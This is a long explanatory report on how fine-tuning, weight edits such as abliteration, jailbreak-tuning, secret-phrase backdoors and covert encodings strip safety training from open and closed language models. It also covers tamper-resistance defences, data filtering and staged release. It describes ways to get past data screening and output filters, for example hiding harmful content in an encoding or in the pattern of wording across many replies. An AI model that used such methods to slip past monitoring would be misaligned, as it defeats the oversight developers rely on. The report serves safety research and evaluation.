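GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model, looks much more durable than Llama after three fine-tuning passes, but less so after ten. Llama failed first if the threshold for failure is 50 per cent, but only GPT-3.5 Turbo failed if it is 80 per cent. The passes also aren't equivalent between the two models, because the researchers chose Llama's training settings while OpenAI chose most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

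The most important of those settings is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B needed a higher learning rate than Llama 2 7B before harmful fine-tuning removed its safety training, even though Llama 3 was less safe to begin with. A test with fixed settings would therefore make Llama 3 look more durable. Someone who holds the weights can raise the learning rate, so tests should measure durability under the best settings an attacker can find.

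### Why a small update is enough

Fine-tuning looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that makes the example replies more likely:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p(a_i\mid s_i,u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

In example $i$, $s_i$ is the system prompt, $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the desired reply. The sum covers only the $m$ examples, and no term rewards the model for continuing to refuse other requests, so the model keeps refusing them only if the update happens not to change that behavior.

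Often it does not, because refusal depends so much on the first few tokens of a reply, as the prefill attacks showed. Take again a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a harmful answer. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, that is about −6.9. If fine-tuning raises the log-odds by $\delta$, the new chance is

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,6.9-\delta}}$$

A rise of 3 gives 2 per cent, a rise of 7 gives 52 per cent and a rise of 10 gives 96 per cent. The model only has to learn to start answering, which would take far less data than learning chemistry it had never seen. This would also explain why a few examples change how the model responds to very different requests.

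Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken safety training, though to a lesser degree. Qi and colleagues trained both models for one pass on two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests whose responses got the worst score rose as follows:

| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
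| Second collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The researchers suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its training to refuse. Both explanations fit the log-odds account, since nearly every example in such a collection begins by doing what the user asked. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, while extra passes over the data did not always increase it. Safety declined unevenly, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories in both models.

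A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore weaken its refusals without intending to or noticing. But in a 2025 test of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, discussed below, training on harmless data alone made the models only slightly more harmful.

### The 2023 results on both kinds of model

Qi and colleagues also used openly harmful examples, with five passes each time.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
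|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and took five weight updates on Llama. By comparison, developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

The closed model did worse in every row with fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence that its safety training was less durable. The judge gave its worst score only to the most harmful replies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo may have received that score more often because it was the more capable writer. The table does rule out that OpenAI's safety training gave the model a large advantage once customers could change the weights.

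GPT-4, the strongest closed model of the time, was no harder to change. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained it on 340 examples and tested it with 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training. The original GPT-4 complied with only four requests, all mild, including tax advice and an email promoting payday loans. The tuned version complied with 56, or 94.9 per cent.

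With 59 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that result is about 86 to 99 per cent. The researchers also drew the training examples and the test requests from the same two collections, which is a bigger worry. They therefore wrote 16 harder requests. The tuned model answered ten directly and the other six after some preliminary conversation. Such conversation did not work on the original GPT-4.

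Fine-tuning also left GPT-4's abilities mostly intact. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82.0 to 81.3 per cent, and its largest drop across five benchmarks was three percentage points. Zhan and colleagues estimated the total cost at under $245. About $63 of that was for fine-tuning, and most of the rest was for writing the harmful requests.

For open weights, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported much the same. With one graphics processor (GPU) and less than $200, they cut the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1 per cent on two sets of harmful requests, and it kept its scores on two general benchmarks. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a standard way to make fine-tuning cheap. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights $W$ directly, it trains two thin matrices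 and adds their product:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 128,000 numbers, or 0.2 per cent as many. Such small additions can undo refusals, which supports the idea that safety training makes a shallow change.

According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard methods, removing it from Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes on one GPU and cost under $2.50. The result can be a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can attach to their own copies of the model, so only one person needs to do the fine-tuning. Better attack methods account for much of the drop in GPU time, so a measurement from one year is a poor guide to what the same model will withstand later.

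### Whether screening can protect a closed service

Customers who fine-tune a closed model must give their training data to the developer, who can inspect, change or refuse it. These results don't account for this advantage over open-weight models.

OpenAI's early screening of fine-tuning data was weak. Its service accepted all 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. The company's separate moderation tool flagged only 17 per cent of the requests and 21 per cent of the answers in them. Better screening was possible, since the researchers' GPT-4 judge gave all 100 its worst score. OpenAI added filters after Zhan and colleagues reported their attack, but the attack's training examples still passed when the paper was published. But the ten obedience examples contained no openly harmful text for a filter to detect, and the GPT-4 judge missed them too.

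A developer can also mix its own refusal examples into every customer's fine-tuning data, but it can't make people who train open weights on their own computers do the same. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusal examples to the 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that received the worst score fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the 1.8 per cent before fine-tuning.

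Testing the tuned model before the customer can use it fails if the customer has trained in a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues built such a model from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The worst score went to 4.2 per cent of its replies without the phrase, which an auditor might well accept, and to 63.3 per cent with it.

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked GPT-4 through fine-tuning. They taught the model a private encoding, then trained it to answer harmful requests written in that encoding. Each training example looked harmless or meaningless when inspected. In their test, the tuned model gave no harmful answers to requests in plain English, but it complied with 99.4 per cent of the encoded harmful requests. Filters on the model's inputs and outputs could not detect the harmful content because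 it was encoded.

This attack took much more work than the earlier ones. Teaching the encoding took about 21 million tokens of harmless data, while the whole training set of Zhan and colleagues had fewer than 90,000. Using the encoding also made GPT-4 somewhat less capable, though it still beat large open models of the time on a science test. Screening therefore did not stop a skilled attacker, but it made the attack more work and lowered its quality.

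A stronger claim about screening comes from Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. Their target is any defence that checks one training example or one reply at a time. Write such a check as a function $D(x)$ that returns 1 for a suspicious text and 0 otherwise. A dataset passes if

$$D(x_1)=D(x_2)=\dots=D(x_m)=0$$

If every reply in a fine-tuning dataset is one the original model might have written, a check that rejects any of them must also reject ordinary traffic. A model usually has several natural ways to word the same harmless reply, and an attacker can train it to use the choice of wording as a signal. The dangerous information is then in the pattern across many replies, which a check on single replies cannot detect. Davies and colleagues built attacks of this kind using only harmless-looking text collected from the model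 beforehand.

The argument does not apply to defences that look for patterns across a customer's whole dataset or restrict who may fine-tune. A signal hidden in a reply's wording probably also carries less information than an open answer would. The result is therefore a reason not to rely solely on screening individual examples, and Davies and colleagues call for other kinds of defence.

### Combining jailbreaks with fine-tuning

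The broadest of these tests across developers was *Jailbreak-Tuning*, published by Murphy, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI in July 2025. Many fine-tuning attacks had only partly worked on newer services. The researchers trained models on harmful requests and answers, but added a jailbreak to each request and used the same jailbreak when testing the model. This in effect taught the model to be more vulnerable to that jailbreak.

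The fine-tuning attacks targeted OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, with smaller tests of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These were the strongest models each company let customers fine-tune. The main experiments used three passes over training data with 100 harmful examples hidden among many harmless ones. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku, screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

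The test set had 60 harmful requests in six categories. A judge model scored each reply from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the replies scored 1 and half scored 0, or that every reply scored 0.5, so the average is not the same as an attack success rate.

| Attack | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strong published jailbreaks, no fine-tuning | Below 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, below 0.5 for the other models |
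| Harmful examples alone, GPT-4o | About 0.35 |
| Harmful examples with an innocent instruction about style, GPT-4o | 0.7 or more |
| Harmful examples with the most effective type of jailbreak | 0.8 or more |

The third row is odd because an instruction about style is not a jailbreak and would do nothing by itself. Murphy and colleagues cannot fully explain why such additions help. They found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in training. If that holds up, training a model to resist prompt attacks might also make it somewhat more resistant to fine-tuning, but they had few data points and warn against concluding much from them.

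A typical fine-tuning job on a closed service cost $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 took less than an hour, including ten minutes of an engineer's time. Of four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 mini scored much lower on MMLU after fine-tuning. The judge did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so these results show that the models were willing to help and wrote clearly, but not how dangerous the help was.

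The study also covered two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and as few as ten harmful examples removed almost all of their refusals. Murphy and colleagues used these small models to vary the training settings, which they could not do cheaply on the closed models. The results show that the same kind of attack works on both open-weight and closed models, but not which kind of model is more robust. Finding that out would require applying the same training to GPT-4.1 and an open-weight model of similar ability.

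### What the refusals were holding back

A compliance rate treats a small model that knows little chemistry and a large one that knows a great deal as equally dangerous once neither refuses. FAR.AI's Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure the difference. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$E=\text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance}$$

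and the safety gap as $E$ after someone removes the safeguards minus $E$ before. Accuracy comes from nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless in themselves but test related knowledge. The program takes whichever of the four options the model finds most likely, even if the model would rather refuse, so a refusal does not count as ignorance. Compliance comes from 1,111 openly dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

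Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by abliteration. Their software also searches for good training settings, because small differences in settings have broken safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

Accuracy in biology rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was usually below 5 per cent before removal and as high as 95 per cent afterwards. If compliance rose from 5 to 95 per cent in both models, $E$, the product of accuracy and compliance, would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The gap between $E$ before and after removal grew with model size in both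 families.

Guessing makes the growth in relevant knowledge look smaller than it is, because random answers to four-option questions are right a quarter of the time. After a standard correction for guessing, the share of questions answered from knowledge doubles, from about 40 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 80 per cent for the largest.

Fine-tuning broke down refusals in both large and small models. The gap grew with size because the larger models had more knowledge, not because they lost their refusals more easily. A developer who tests only the version it plans to release would see almost none of this, since $E$ stayed low for most of the original models at every size. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often even before fine-tuning.

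The exact figures are uncertain, partly because multiplying the two measures assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as competently as harmless ones, and it may not. The team's software could not handle the 405-billion-parameter model, so they fine-tuned a compressed version of it separately and could not abliterate it. They tested only two model families, both from 2024.

In tests with the toolkit, fine-tuning made models' answers to harmless trivia questions worse, a drawback for the attacker that earlier studies had mostly missed. A judge rated the answers 10 to 30 percentage points below those of the original models, although the loss was smaller in larger models. Abliteration caused no such loss. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, so studies that rely on multiple-choice tests may overstate how much ability survives fine-tuning.

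### What customers can fine-tune in late 2026

All these attacks on closed models depended on the developer offering fine-tuning, which developers often don't do for their newest models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide recommended GPT-5.6 for new work but listed only models from 2024 or 2025 for fine-tuning. Some customers can also fine-tune GPT-5 through Microsoft's cloud, but only by invitation, according to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page.

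| Service | Closed models listed | Who can fine-tune them | Known screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o (with images), o4-mini | Existing active customers, until 6 January 2027 | Moderation of training data |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini, GPT-5 | GPT-5 by invitation | Safety evaluation before a customer can use a model from a paused job |
| Google Cloud | Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash | Cloud customers | None on training data in the 2025 test |
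| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon's Nova models | Cloud customers | Moderation of training data |

The entries on screening for OpenAI, Google and Amazon are based on the checks Murphy and colleagues encountered in 2025, which any of the three companies may have changed since. Microsoft mentions the safety evaluation in its description of how customers can pause a job. Limiting the amount of training data would not help much. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples, which was enough for Qi and colleagues to compromise a model's safety training in 2023.

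Gemini 3.5 Flash is the most useful model in the table for a new test, because it dates from 2026 and ordinary customers can fine-tune it. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes it in the sample code. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still listed Claude 3 Haiku in July 2026, but FAR.AI had already attacked that model, and because it dates from 2024, testing it again would reveal little about Anthropic's recent training.

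GPT-5 would be harder to test, even for an invited customer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them, whereas the earlier attacks all supplied the desired replies. If the model almost always refuses, a malicious grader has few harmful replies to reward. This may make the method safer, but the results of those attacks do not show whether it does.

### Whether newer models last longer

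There is little evidence that safety training lasts longer in newer models, and some evidence that it doesn't last as long. *Safe LoRA* found Llama 3 slightly harder to change than Llama 2 at fixed fine-tuning settings. Murphy and colleagues, however, found several newer closed models more vulnerable than older ones. On Google's unscreened fine-tuning service, they compared a dataset containing a small share of harmful examples with one made up entirely of them. Moving from the first dataset to the second raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's harmfulness score by around 50 points but Gemini 2.0 Flash's by only 10 to 20, probably because the small share had already caused most of the damage to the newer model.

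There is no outside evidence on how long safety training lasts under fine-tuning in closed models that customers cannot fine-tune. GPT-5.5 resisted FAR.AI's search for a universal jailbreak, but that search tested prompts, not fine-tuning. OpenAI does not list the model for fine-tuning, so nobody outside the company can compare its durability with that of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 make it unwise to assume that GPT-5.5's refusals would last longer, but those are older models with older training. OpenAI could run the test itself, as it did with gpt-oss before releasing the weights.

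*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open releases would not fix the underlying problem, because the fine-tuning attack of Qi and colleagues worked on both open and closed models. Safety training was indeed no more durable in the closed models that researchers could fine-tune. The argument is less convincing about the risk to the public, because it assumes that most commercial models offer fine-tuning, and the newest closed models often do not. Developers can also monitor and remove tuned models that stay on their servers.

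*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) states that fine-tuning can undo safety training in both open-weight and closed models, but that the problem is far cheaper to exploit, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The claim about cost needs qualifying, because an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, used only ten examples and cost less than $0.20. Screening has since made closed services more expensive to attack, but nobody can screen the fine-tuning of an open-weight model on a private computer.

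Closed models' safety advantage under fine-tuning therefore comes from their developers' control over who may train them and where they run. Better safety training may also contribute in the newest models, but outsiders cannot check this. Developers of open-weight models give up that control on release, so they would need safety training that survives deliberate modification. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such training as promising but so far hard to make robust.

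## What a developer can do before releasing weights

A developer has four main ways to limit misuse before publishing a model's weights. It can train the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, test how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, or give a few vetted users access first. Training and filtering change the weights that people download, while testing and staged release help the developer decide whether and when to publish them.

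### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper resistance is how well safeguards in released weights withstand deliberate modification. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a well-known way to increase it, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Unlike ordinary safety training, which adjusts the weights until the model behaves well, TAR adjusts them until the model would still behave well after someone had fine-tuned it to misbehave.

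TAR runs one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, the training program copies the current model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning. In the outer loop, it measures how much of the safeguard survived in the attacked copy and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will hold up better. The outer loop must also preserve the model's ordinary abilities, so it minimises the sum of two losses:

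$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $a$ for an attack drawn from the training set of attacks $A$, and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after that attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attack has undone the safeguard, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the unattacked model has lost ordinary ability. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these losses. Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the weights after 64 steps of attack takes a lot of computation, so TAR uses an approximation. It finds the change that would lower $L_{\text{TR}}$ for the attacked copy and applies that change to the original.

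For their main tests, Tamirisa and colleagues suppressed Llama 3 8B's knowledge of one hazardous subject at a time, then ran 750 rounds of the outer loop. They measured the knowledge with WMDP, a set of four-option questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The questions are harmless in themselves but test related expertise. They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on each model, most of them 500 steps long.

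| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

A model treated with RMU, an earlier method of suppressing knowledge, scored 31.2 per cent on biosecurity before the attacks and 64.9 per cent afterwards, so TAR looked like a large advance. However, TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded on 63.9 per cent of requests to a TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama 3.

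### What happened when the attack settings changed

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the biosecurity model that the TAR team had published. At the time, the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but a revised version of the paper claims resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps.

Qi and colleagues first reran three of the original attacks five times each with the original software, changing only the random seed. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third recovered about 45 per cent accuracy. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60 per cent, close to the score of the undefended model. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate, but they understated what an attacker could achieve by trying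 repeatedly.

The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program and changed the learning rate schedule. TAR mostly disrupted the first few steps of an attack, which produced enormous updates that probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. The new schedule kept the updates small. Tamirisa and colleagues had a similar problem during development, when an early version of their method stopped attackers only briefly. Switching to a different loss fixed this for the attacks they trained against.

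Suppressed knowledge also sometimes remained in the model. An earlier version of the TAR model scored about 25 per cent on WMDP's biosecurity questions in the standard format, but over 45 per cent when the testers put the same questions in Llama's chat format. The TAR team released a second version without this problem, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and did badly on subjects unrelated to biology.

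| Test | Original Llama 3 8B | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The TAR paper had measured ordinary ability on MMLU, the test in the table on which the model's score fell least. The last row shows that training the model to lose one kind of dangerous knowledge also made it more willing to answer harmful requests in general.

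A second defence, RepNoise, also did worse in later tests than its developers had reported. They found that a Llama 2 model protected by RepNoise still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with shuffled data, the worst of five runs at two of the learning rates left the model about as harmful as an undefended one. They compare the problem to rating safes. A TL-15 certificate means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a claim about a model's tamper resistance should be just as specific about the attacker's tools and time.

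### Defences tested in 2026

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searches for effective attack settings for each model instead of fixing them in advance. The researchers ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including five with a published defence. The models had up to 8 billion parameters. For each attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. A judge scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1.

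Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR did best of the five defences, with a worst-case score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama 3 8B. But its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 18 per cent before any attack, against 45 per cent for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would accept such a large loss of accuracy for so small a gain in robustness.

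Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. None withstood the full-strength attacks without ruining the model, and two greatly reduced the Llama models' abilities while leaving most of the harmfulness in place. Some helped against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. A defence called Booster, tuned for that attack, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could protect a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few harmful examples, but a determined attacker would use more steps. After the full-strength version of the same attack, scores were still at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.

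Other researchers need to test published claims that a defence resists fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best result other researchers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Fine-tuning is also only one way to tamper with a model. A defence called SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. For any text, a model's gradient gives the direction in which training on that text would move the weights. SEAM trains the model to minimise

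$$\cos\big(\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta),\ \nabla L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)\big)$$

which is −1 when the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposite directions. Each step that makes harmful answers more likely then makes ordinary answers less likely, so the attacker ends up with a broken model. But the penalty applies only to someone who takes training steps.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked SEAM and TAR versions of Llama 3.1 8B without any training, using abliteration, the weight edit that suppresses refusals.

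| Model | BeaverTails requests, before → after edit | AdvBench requests, before → after edit |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62–68% |

SEAM improved refusals when nobody attacked the model, but the edit removed nearly all of that benefit. TAR held up better, though the size of its advantage is unclear because Kuo and colleagues report two very different success rates for attacks on it on HarmBench, 33 and 77 per cent. An attack counts as successful on a request if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. This favours the attacker but is only somewhat unrealistic, because the ten best variants, chosen beforehand on other requests, gave 85 per cent of the full effect on average.

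Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the attacks simulated during training, which cut the success rates of abliteration and prefilling by 10 to 20 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same weakness in a model with a self-destructive safeguard and in one whose developers had built safety into pretraining. It recommends that developers test a model at the level of prompts, internal activations and weights before releasing it.

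### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences try to block access to knowledge the model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead tried to keep models from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon from the training data.

To find this text, they had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter dropped any document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. A gentler version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which let about half of them through. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

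The filtered models scored at chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining. They also matched an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. This is the best reported result on tamper resistance so far, with the smallest measured loss of ordinary ability.

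Teaching a model knowledge it lacks is harder than removing a refusal, because the attacker has to supply the knowledge. Suppose answering a dangerous question takes 200 specialised facts. If the model has learned them all but refuses to answer, ten training examples may be enough to change how it begins its replies, which makes all 200 facts available at once. If it never learned them, ten examples can teach it only the facts they contain, and the attacker may have to repeat each fact several times.

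O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful topics, to an unfiltered model. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The model quickly regained its knowledge of the hazardous biology, although the articles were not about that subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models this knowledge.

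An attacker can also use the prompt to supply the information that filtering removed. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

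How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without the model. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that experts are better than novices at finding the right paper, and that expert models may likewise be better at it than novice models. They know of no test of this on large models.

The resistance to fine-tuning has limits too. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. Good training data may be a bigger one, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. The models were also small and had no training as chat assistants, and the tests were only multiple-choice questions about harmless related knowledge. The people who built the defence also chose the attacks, and TAR's history is a good reason to want independent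 tests.

Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any special information, whereas describing a laboratory technique requires precise information that comes from a small set of documents. Filtering out skills such as hacking raises a different problem, because the same knowledge helps people defend their systems.

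Removing only part of the biology data from pretraining may achieve little, as OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models differ in other respects, so the comparison is loose. But a fact that appears in many documents will still appear in many after a dataset is halved, and a large model may learn it from only a few.

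### Measuring the worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, rather than relying on the filter. The attacker they had in mind was a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing that could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

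They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its score on a difficult science test. They then trained it to do well at biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and at hacking exercises.

One biology test shows why this was necessary. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of free-response questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the malicious training, it scored higher than human experts.

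Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, worse on the other three, and worse overall at cybersecurity. The retrained model fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was on average about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with open models, but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion helped OpenAI decide to release the model.

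The comparison with other open models was cautious in that it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI did not give DeepSeek's or anyone else's model the same malicious training. The reasoning behind the decision to release is easier to question. Withholding a model protects few people if an equally capable one is already public, but each release then becomes the standard for judging the next. Ten releases that each added three points to a biology score would all look marginal but together add thirty. The estimate also reflects the methods available in 2025, and people can go on improving a downloaded model for years.

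Few developers have published anything similar. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Dombrowski and colleagues write that Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities in its Llama models.

### Releasing in stages

In August 2026, Z.ai had a model, GLM-5.3, that was harder to call marginal. In Z.ai's own tests, it found known software vulnerabilities slightly more often than the best closed models, scoring 84.5 per cent on the CyberGym benchmark against 83.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 but well below Mythos 5's 78.0. Filtering could hardly have prevented these abilities, because Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

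Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released.

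OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the strongest public criticism on 17 August, when he linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and warned that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. It also suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks in the British and American government tests. With their safeguards off, the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. K3's result is only weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2 per cent for K3.

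A delay can give defenders a head start. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Each flaw fixed before the release is one fewer for attackers to find with the model. But two weeks is a short time to fix hundreds of flaws and get users to install the updates. A delay also cannot make the weights harder to tamper with unless the developer uses the time to change them, and no known method would reliably make them tamper-resistant in two weeks.

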